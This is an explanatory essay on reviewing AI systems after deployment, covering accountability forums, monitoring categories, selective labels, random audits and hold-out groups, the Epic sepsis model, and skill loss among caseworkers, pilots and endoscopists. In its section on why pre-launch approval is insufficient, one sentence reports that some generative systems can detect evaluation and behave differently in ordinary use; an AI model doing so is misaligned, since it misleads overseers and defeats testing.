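# Governance review of deployed AI systems: who examines outcomes, capability and institutional effects after launch

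## What it means to review an AI system after launch

In a governance review of a deployed AI system, people who can demand an explanation and get a response examine a system that an organisation already uses in its work. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment among the fields where organisations already rely on automated processes to make decisions about people. Most formal testing of AI systems still happens before launch, on historical data and standard test sets, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026). Review after launch examines whether the system's decisions are good, whether staff could still do the work without it, who answers for its errors, and how it changes the organisation that uses it.

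### Providers, deployers and AI-influenced decisions

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, calls the two main parties providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A ministry that builds a tool for its own staff is both. When the provider and deployer are separate, the evidence is split between them, because the provider knows the design and the training data while the deployer sees the cases.

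An AI-influenced decision is a decision about a person or a case in which an AI system recommends, ranks, filters or decides, with or without human sign-off. The definition is wide on purpose. Cobbe and colleagues likewise include decisions that a human bases "in whole or in part" on a system's output, whereas the EU's data protection law keeps its stricter standards for decisions that a machine takes alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which tells federal departments when their rules on automation apply, has everyday examples of each form of influence:

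- Recommending: a system reads an application for a benefit and recommends approval or denial to an officer.
- Ranking: a résumé-screening tool picks the top candidates for interview, and the recruiter may never open the other files.
- Deciding with human sign-off: the system makes the final decision and an officer reviews it.

The Canadian guide leaves out software that applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying such a rule takes no judgement.

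### An invented case: the benefits agency

Imagine a benefits agency whose 60 caseworkers decide 40,000 claims a year. A model flags 4,000 of those claims for fraud investigation, so each caseworker decides about 667 claims a year, including about 67 flagged ones. The software company that sold the agency the model is the provider, and the agency is the deployer.

Although a caseworker decides every claim, humans may not be making all the decisions. The Canadian guide counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as a separate decision, which the caseworker's signature on the claim does not obviously cover. The 36,000 claims without a flag are arguably AI-influenced too, because a caseworker who knows that the model did not flag a claim may read it less closely.

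### Monitoring, evaluation, audit, investigation and review

Five activities go by similar names and often draw on the same data. They differ in the question each one answers.

| Activity | Question | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What is the system doing, and is that changing? | Technical staff of the deployer or provider, often with automated tools | Logs, trends, alerts |
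| Evaluation | How well does the system do on a given test or against a comparison? | Provider, deployer or outside researchers | A score or an estimate of an effect |
| Audit | Does the system, or the way people manage it, meet stated criteria? | Someone independent of those who run it | Findings against each criterion |
| Incident investigation | What went wrong in this event, and why? | Provider, deployer or a public authority | An account of causes, with proposed fixes |
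| Review | On all the evidence, should use of the system go on as it is? | A body that can demand answers and a response | A judgement that someone has to act on |

Practitioners do not reliably distinguish between monitoring, evaluation and audit. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement, including evaluation. Vadlamani and colleagues use the report's categories of monitoring as categories of audit. A participant at one of the workshops behind the NIST report asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?"

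An audit needs an independent examiner and written criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues show what happens when the criteria are disputed, using the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant in the US criminal justice system will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false positives, people it marked as likely reoffenders who did not reoffend, fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. The two analyses can rest on the same data and still conflict, so more monitoring would not have settled the argument.

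An incident investigation starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. Developers are well placed to do this because they have the documentation and full access to the system. However, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that if the reports stay inside the company, outsiders cannot analyse the causes or hold the developer to account.

A review can use the products of all four other activities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes post-deployment assessment as a comparison of real-world outcomes with the earlier risk analysis, so a review also needs a record, made before launch, of what people expected. For the invented agency, that could be one line in the purchase file stating how many of the 4,000 flags a year should turn out to be fraud.

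A review also cannot rely on automated alerts alone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly recorded AI incidents and found that internal monitoring caught only 24 of them, though public records over-represent incidents that outsiders noticed.

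### When a dashboard counts as review

Many organisations would point to a dashboard if asked how they review their AI systems. Whether that is adequate depends on what accountability means, and most writers on algorithms borrow their definition from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

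Suppose the invented agency puts a dashboard on its intranet, where any employee can see the weekly share of claims that the model flags, the model's uptime and the average time to a decision. The dashboard provides information about conduct, but meets little else in Bovens's definition. No particular body receives the figures, so there is no forum. The data team publishes them by choice and could stop at any time, so there is no obligation. If the share of flagged claims rises from 10% to 14%, nobody has to explain why, and nobody can question the team, judge its work or impose consequences. The dashboard is therefore a transparent form of monitoring, but not review. Bovens also makes this distinction, writing that openness can give a forum the information it needs but does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by any specific forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the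 same view of algorithmic systems, that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

A small change could make the same dashboard part of a review. For example, the head of the fraud unit could be required to present it to a committee every quarter, explain why the figures changed and answer questions, and the committee could have the power to get the model suspended.

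Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, and some would settle for reporting, justification and debate. Bovens thinks the possibility is essential because it separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. But he prefers the looser word "consequences", since in many countries an ombudsman cannot formally punish anyone and still secures redress. Another body can also impose the consequences. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their own recommendations and rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. By that standard, a committee that can only advise still holds the fraud unit to account if someone with power over the system acts on its advice often enough for the unit to take that prospect seriously, but a committee whose advice managers have always ignored is hard to distinguish from the dashboard.

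Bovens's definition determines only whether an arrangement counts as accountability. He rightly treats its adequacy as a separate question, because a committee could satisfy every part of the definition and still approve a model every quarter without understanding it. The committee also needs records to examine, but the people who build and use a system may never think to record the organisational side of a decision, such as who chose the threshold for a flag. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as "unwitting opacity". A relationship between a fraud unit and a committee also leaves out the claimants. For this reason, *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum.

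### Why approval before launch is not enough

An AI system needs review after launch because its approval applies to a particular combination of inputs, users, model and purpose, and each of them can change. Tests before launch still catch certain kinds of failure when it is easiest to reject the system, and they provide the baseline for later comparison.

A deployed model's inputs change as conditions change. A rise in rents or a new benefit rule would alter what an ordinary claim looks like, and a model that learned from older claims may start to flag honest ones. This drift can be hard to detect because the correct answers needed to check the model are often late, expensive or missing, as Rao and colleagues report from the research literature. The invented agency, for example, learns something about the claims it investigates but very little about fraud among the 36,000 it does not investigate.

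Users adapt to the system. Claimants may learn which phrases get a claim flagged, and caseworkers may come to trust the flags more or less than they did in the first month. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that such feedback between people and a system can amplify the system's biases, an effect that no test on a fixed data set would detect.

The model changes when the provider updates it, and one participant in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to check vendors' new features before they go live. Generative systems can also respond differently to the same input. Researchers have found that some can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

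A system's purpose changes when a manager finds a second use for it, and the rules then call for a new review. The Government of Canada tells departments to treat an existing system as new and redo its impact assessment if they extend it to a different group of clients or use it to deliver another service. Routine maintenance and minor retraining do not trigger this requirement. The AI Act has a comparable concept, "substantial modification", which includes unplanned changes that alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

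Both rules apply when somebody changes a system or its use. If the claims slowly shift, or if how closely caseworkers read them does, nothing prompts anyone to reopen the approval. This is the strongest reason to review a system that nobody has changed.

### The state of monitoring practice

The NIST report, numbered AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, is a useful guide to how far practice has come. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for experts from federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one with the NIST AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, which led to six categories of monitoring. Each has its own guiding question, and the invented agency could ask a version of all six:

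- Functionality: does the system still work as intended? (Do the flags find fraud as often as they did at launch?)
- Operational: does it give consistent service? (Do flags arrive before the caseworker decides?)
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? (Can a caseworker tell why a claim has a flag?)
- Security: can it withstand attack and misuse? (Can an organised group learn to avoid flags?)
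- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and directives? (Does the agency have a legal basis for every data source it uses?)
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? (Do people with a good claim stop applying?)

Rao and colleagues found agreement, both among workshop participants and in the literature, that monitoring after launch is necessary, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". Participants said it is often unclear what to measure, and that they lacked baselines and thresholds for deciding when to act on a deviation. Human factors produced the widest range of difficulties and took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the staff worked from notes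 rather than recordings, and a count of what participants mentioned does not establish how common a problem is or which methods work. The focus is on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning, which would include a fraud model.

Open questions include how often to monitor, whether the level of risk should determine the effort, and how monitoring relates to auditing. The most basic questions are about responsibility. Participants asked who should do the monitoring and who has to remedy an incident, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An organisation that cannot answer this last question may display problems on a dashboard without anyone fixing them.

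### Four things to review

NIST's categories cover the system and the components that interact with it directly. Rao and colleagues left out wider social and economic measurements to keep the task manageable. A body reviewing the invented agency's use of the model needs a wider scope that covers four things.

Outcomes are the effects of the decisions on claimants and the agency, compared with a baseline. A model can keep working as intended while decisions get worse, for instance if its flags make caseworkers so suspicious that they refuse honest claims.

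Capability is what the 60 caseworkers and the agency as a whole can do without the model, including recognising when a flag is wrong. None of NIST's six questions covers whether the staff could still find fraud if the model were unavailable for a month.

Responsibility is about who answers for a harm. When a mistaken flag leaves an honest claimant without money for weeks, the software company, the manager who bought the model and the caseworker who handled the claim can each blame one of the others.

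Institutional effects are lasting changes in how the agency decides, whom it serves and who can challenge it. They may build up without any incident. For example, if caseworkers start expecting every flagged claimant to prove their honesty, the agency has changed its standard of proof without any official deciding to change it.

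## Reviewing outcomes: did decisions get better or worse?

An outcome review compares the decisions an organisation makes with an AI system to those it would have made without one. At the invented benefits agency, reviewers would want to know whether the model's flags help caseworkers find more improper claims (claims the agency should not pay as submitted) and investigate fewer honest claimants. Reviewers can't observe the same claim both with and without the model, so they have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and relying on the agency's ordinary records can badly mislead them.

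### Model accuracy and decision quality

A model's accuracy is how often its outputs are correct, but decisions also depend on what people do with those outputs. Caseworkers may ignore correct flags or trust wrong ones. Some flags only point out what an experienced caseworker would have noticed anyway.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge received the recommendation in a random subset of hearings and decided without it in the rest.

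The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. So the tool probably changed some decisions, but it made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions, such as demanding cash bail from someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, at least on missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail unnecessarily.

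These results come from one county and do not establish whether risk scores help elsewhere. But a test of the tool's accuracy would not have revealed the main finding, because it would not have examined the judge's decisions.

It is also harder to find out what people would have done than what a model would have done. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that an organisation can rerun a model on last year's cases, but has no equivalent way to see what a loan officer would have decided without the model's advice.

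### What distorts the comparison

An organisation often learns the outcome only for cases it decided in a particular way. This is called the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded true answer for a case. D'Amour traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. He encountered the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When loan officers approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, the company later saw whether the borrower repaid, so he could check the model's decision. When the officers refused an applicant whom the model would have accepted, there was no repayment record, so nobody could tell whether the model was right.

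The invented agency has the same gap for its 36,000 unflagged claims. Its records could look identical whether the model missed a tenth of improper claims or half of them, as long as its flags were equally accurate in both cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

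Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing labels by giving more weight to the checked cases that most resemble the unchecked ones. For an exact answer, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires that the recorded data capture whatever influenced which cases were checked, and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. The first condition fails when a judge reacts to something absent from the file, and the second fails at the agency, which never investigates unflagged claims. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew.

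Labels may also arrive late. If a fraud investigation takes eight months and an appeal takes longer, a review at the end of the first year will rely on the cases that finished quickly, which are probably the simple ones. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. For example, a hospital could check a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. The agency could count how many flagged claims fail an initial document check. The earlier outcome could stop tracking the one that matters, so the agency would still need to finish the slow investigations and compare the two outcomes.

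Predictions can change the outcomes they predict. When doctors act on a model's alerts, more effective treatment makes the model look less accurate. Suppose a hospital model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of those deteriorations. Only 10 of the 100 alerts then appear correct in the records, although the model was right about 40.

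Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on hospital records. They took patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, and gave some of them a simulated treatment that sometimes prevented the bad outcome. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell steeply, even though its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the model's measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) by about 40% and its positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct) by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a model that was helping patients.

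Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction. In the simplest case, it works like this:

*true share of correct alerts = observed share + (share of all patients whom the model saved from the outcome ÷ share of all patients with an alert)*

In the example of 1,000 patients, that is 10% + (3% ÷ 10%) = 40%, which is the right answer. The difficulty is the 3%, which the hospital can only get from an estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate depends on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. So far the correction has succeeded only in simulations, and it applies to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

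The way staff respond to a model's flags can make the model look better or worse than it is. An investigator who knows that the model flagged a claim may search harder and find an error that she would have overlooked in another file. But if a caseworker phones a flagged claimant who then corrects the form, the agency may record a proper claim and count the flag as a false alarm. The agency cannot tell from its records alone which effect is larger.

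The mix of cases changes too. Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that an unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a version retrained weekly ended at 0.838.

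A model can become less useful for decisions even when its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, holds steady. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had a slightly higher AUROC over the next six years (0.875 on average, up from 0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital that planned beds by adding up the model's predictions would have been wrong by several beds a day.

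A simple comparison of results before and after launch is weak evidence of a model's effect. If improper claims fall in the month when an agency introduces both a model and a simpler application form, the form may have caused the drop. A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret. Ansari and colleagues note that patients may fare no better after a hospital adopts an accurate model because clinicians do not trust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

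### What a random audit sample adds

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to check a random sample of cases. Investigators at the hypothetical agency find that 800 of the 4,000 flagged claims are improper. Without a random check, the agency knows only that 20% of flags are right, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the model is poor.

Suppose the agency also investigates a random 720 of the 36,000 unflagged claims and finds 18 improper ones. It can then estimate what the model missed:

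- Rate among unflagged claims: 18 ÷ 720 = 2.5%
- Improper claims missed: 2.5% × 36,000 = 900
- Share of improper claims that the model finds: 800 ÷ (800 + 900) = 47%

Based on the sample, the model finds slightly less than half of the improper claims. Of the claims it flags, 20% are improper, which is eight times the rate among unflagged claims.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on 18 claims. The standard error of the 2.5% rate is √(0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 720), or about 0.58 percentage points, so a 95% interval based on the normal approximation runs from about 1.36% to 3.64%. That means between 490 and 1,310 missed claims, and the model could be finding between 38% and 62% of improper claims. This interval is itself rough because the sample contains so few improper claims. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, gives about 570 to 1,410 missed claims.

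Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many random investigations, or 2,880 a year. Even the 720 add 18% to the investigators' workload, and 702 of them involve people whose claims turn out to be proper. The agency also needs legal power to investigate someone without a specific suspicion. To keep the comparison fair, it should mix the random claims with the flagged ones and hide from investigators which are which. Unlike in a seeded-error test, where reviewers plant known errors, nobody knows in advance which of the random claims are improper.

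I would treat a sample like this as the minimum for any system that decides which cases get checked, because none of the agency's other options shows how much the model misses.

### Comparing decisions with and without the system

An audit sample measures what the model misses, but not whether caseworkers would have done better without the model. To find that out, the agency needs a hold-out group, a random set of claims that caseworkers review without seeing the flags.

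Suppose the agency holds out 4,000 of its 40,000 claims from the model. Caseworkers choose 400 of these to investigate and find 60 improper claims, or 1.5% of the 4,000. Among the other 36,000 claims, the model flags 3,600 and investigators find 720 improper ones, or 2% of the 36,000. That difference of 0.5 percentage points would mean about 200 more improper claims found in a full year, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 360. The model probably helps, but the agency cannot tell whether the benefit is small or large.

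The agency still does not know how many improper claims either group contains. But since it split the claims at random, both groups should contain about the same share, so caseworkers who find 0.5 points more must also miss 0.5 points fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove more generally that a random split identifies the difference in error rates between people with and without AI advice, even when selective labels hide the error rate of each. For a model that would decide alone, the same trial gives only a range.

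The proof assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the human decision. This assumption would fail if claimants behaved differently after learning that the caseworker had seen a flag, as they might. Caseworkers who see flags on most claims may also learn which kinds of claims the model tends to flag and apply the same pattern to the hold-out claims, making the two groups more alike. And if caseworkers have lost practice at choosing claims for themselves, the comparison will overstate the model's benefit, because they will do worse on the hold-out claims than the agency's staff would have done before launch.

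The example keeps the rate of investigation at 10% in both groups. If the model led to more investigations, the agency would have to weigh the extra improper claims it caught against the extra honest people it investigated. D'Amour observes that the two kinds of error can harm different parties. In lending, the lender loses money on bad loans and can find them in its records, but those records don't show which applicants it harmed by wrongly refusing them.

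A staggered rollout is easier to arrange. The agency could give the flags to 30 randomly chosen caseworkers in January and to the other 30 in July, and compare the two groups in the months between. This delays any benefit by six months for half the staff. The comparison also ends once everyone has the flags, so it covers only the early months, when caseworkers are still getting used to them. If the agency cannot randomise at all, it could compare claims that score just above the threshold for a flag with those just below it, which should be nearly alike. This takes little work but applies only to borderline claims.

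Averages can hide harm to particular groups, so reviewers also need to break the results down by group, which can leave too little data on each one. If one group files 10% of the unflagged claims, the agency's random sample will include about 72 claims from that group and perhaps two improper ones, too few to support any conclusion. The agency would have to sample that group more heavily, which means investigating more of its honest members. Using only the flagged claims would be worse, because if the model flags one group more often, investigators will find more improper claims in that group even if its members are no more likely to submit them.

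Appeals are useful evidence of wrongful refusals, and the agency already collects them. But they are also selective labels. Suppose claimants appeal 40 of 200 refusals and win 20 of those appeals. If every appeal was decided correctly, at least 10% of the refusals were wrong. The figure could in principle be as high as 90%, because nobody has checked the 160 unchallenged refusals. Checking a random sample of those refusals would narrow the range and might help the people who were least able to appeal.

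### The objection to withholding a useful system

Hold-out groups raise an ethical problem because, if a system helps people, the organisation is knowingly giving some of them worse treatment to measure its effect. Ansari and colleagues raise this concern about hospitals, where a tool becomes the standard of care as clinicians build it into their routine. Withholding its output could then put patients at risk or reduce the attention they receive.

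The main reply is that the objection assumes the system helps, which is what the trial is supposed to find out. In Dane County, decisions were about as good in hearings without a recommendation as in hearings with one. People in a hold-out group also receive the service that everyone received before launch, and a human still makes the decision. If the system turns out to be harmful, they will have avoided that harm.

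This reply is strong at launch but weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. It is also weaker where staff have come to depend on the system, since removing it no longer restores the old service. Organisations should therefore run the comparison early, limit its size and decide in advance what result would end it. Later, they can use methods that withhold nothing, such as random audits or the correction by Ansari and colleagues, though these require extra assumptions.

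The stakes also matter, because hiding a warning about a deadly infection could kill a patient, while hiding a fraud flag mostly costs the agency some money and may spare an honest claimant an investigation.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

One of the most closely studied deployed models scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

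Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model in 2021, covering 38,455 hospitalisations. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed two in three cases of sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

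One possible cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may arrive too late to help.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently, which allowed a direct comparison on the same patients.

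| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alerts, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at one site.

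The feedback problem also affected this study. It counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the switch, which is reassuring, but which patients received the diagnosis could still have changed. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing alerts to clinicians, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

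Despite its size, the study was not designed to find out whether fewer patients died. Research on a different sepsis alert, called TREWS, came closer to answering that question. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, so patients who got a fast response may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

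As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### How many hospitals check their models

A model's accuracy can vary between hospitals, so each hospital needs to check it on its own patients. Nong and colleagues examined how many do in a January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, using a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive, and 44% had checked for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals were more likely to check if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models.

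A later federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports higher evaluation rates than Nong and colleagues. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2023, 80% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 73% for bias. The difference probably comes from how each analysis counted. Only 63% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which is close to the figures from Nong and colleagues.

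| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, any models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, any models | 73% | 74% |
| After implementation, all or most models | not asked | 58% |
| After implementation, any models | not asked | 79% |

The clearest change is that hospitals that already evaluated some models now evaluate more of them. But these are self-reports, usually from one person such as the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals responded in 2024. A further 18% answered "don't know" when asked whether they evaluated models after implementation, and only about 3% said they did not. The survey's categories also cover a wide range of effort. A hospital could truthfully report evaluating accuracy, bias and performance after launch without comparing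 how its doctors treat patients with and without the model.

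## Capability loss: what people and organisations stop being able to do

Capability loss is a decline in what people or an organisation can do without an AI system, including how well they can judge its output. It is easy to miss while the system works, because nobody has to do the job without it. An outcome review can find that decisions have improved even as staff become less able to make them alone. A good model may cause both changes, because people who can rely on it have less reason to practise.

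### Three levels of capability loss

A person can lose skill at the task itself. At the invented benefits agency, a caseworker who relies on the model's flags may become worse at spotting suspicious claims that the model misses.

A person can also lose the ability to judge the system's output. The same caseworker might still investigate claims competently but fail to notice that a flag is based on a misread payslip.

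Finally, the organisation can lose the ability to work without the system. This ability depends on staff numbers, written procedures and access to data as well as on skill. About 3,333 claims would arrive if the agency's model were unavailable for a month. If picking out the suspicious ones by hand added 15 minutes per claim, the work would take about 833 extra hours, or 14 for each of the agency's 60 caseworkers. An agency that cut its staff after launch may not have those hours, however skilled the remaining caseworkers are. But five caseworkers who had kept the skill could do the work if they did nothing else that month, even if most of the others were out of practice.

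### Automation bias, unlearned skills and obsolete skills

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can affect someone on their first day with a system. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe it as an acute failure of judgement in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about a medical study of the same name. Skills change more slowly, as people practise a task less. More time to check would help a caseworker who accepts the system's flags without looking, but not one who no longer knows what to look for.

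Newcomers may never acquire a skill that their older colleagues have, and the organisation then loses that capability as experienced staff leave. Comparing each person with their own past performance would not reveal this loss, because no individual gets worse.

People can safely lose some skills because they no longer need them. For example, a reviewer has no reason to object if caseworkers can no longer find a file in a card index that the agency no longer has.

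### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for expecting capability loss comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants in which an operator supervises an automatic control system. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which often means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
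2. People lose skills that they do not use. Their physical control becomes less precise, and they find it harder to recall what they know.
3. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary work, because something has probably gone wrong.
4. Supervising requires knowledge of the task too, because the supervisor must know what the system should be doing.
5. Today's supervisors learned the task by doing it, and later generations will not have had that experience.

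Automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

The argument applies only to the parts of a job that people stop doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. The invented agency's caseworkers still investigate 4,000 flagged claims a year, so they should stay good at investigating, but they no longer practise choosing which claims to investigate.

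People who take over from an automated system need to know the current situation as well as how to do the work. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A caseworker who has to replace the model during an outage may know how to recognise fraud in general but not which schemes are common that month.

### Pilots and the skills that fade

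An older study in aviation tested whether unused skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots' manual control was mostly intact. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or its steering guidance, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases. They missed an assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

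Navigation without the computer went much worse. All 16 pilots had trained with older radio beacons, but none had practised with them recently. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. All 16 pilots remarked on a faulty altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

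Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues with a similar pattern. After four months without flying, pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Bainbridge's claim that skills fade therefore looks stronger for diagnosis and planning than for well-learned physical control. This is a concern for organisations using AI, which mostly takes over cognitive work.

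The simulator study can't establish that automation caused the errors, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They may have lost skill by paying less attention to the automation, or easily distracted people may just be worse navigators.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

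The best-known evidence on capability loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Afterwards, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

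The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Inexperience is unlikely to explain the fall, because each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A change in the patients is more plausible, but the recorded differences do not explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so the adjustment could have missed other differences.

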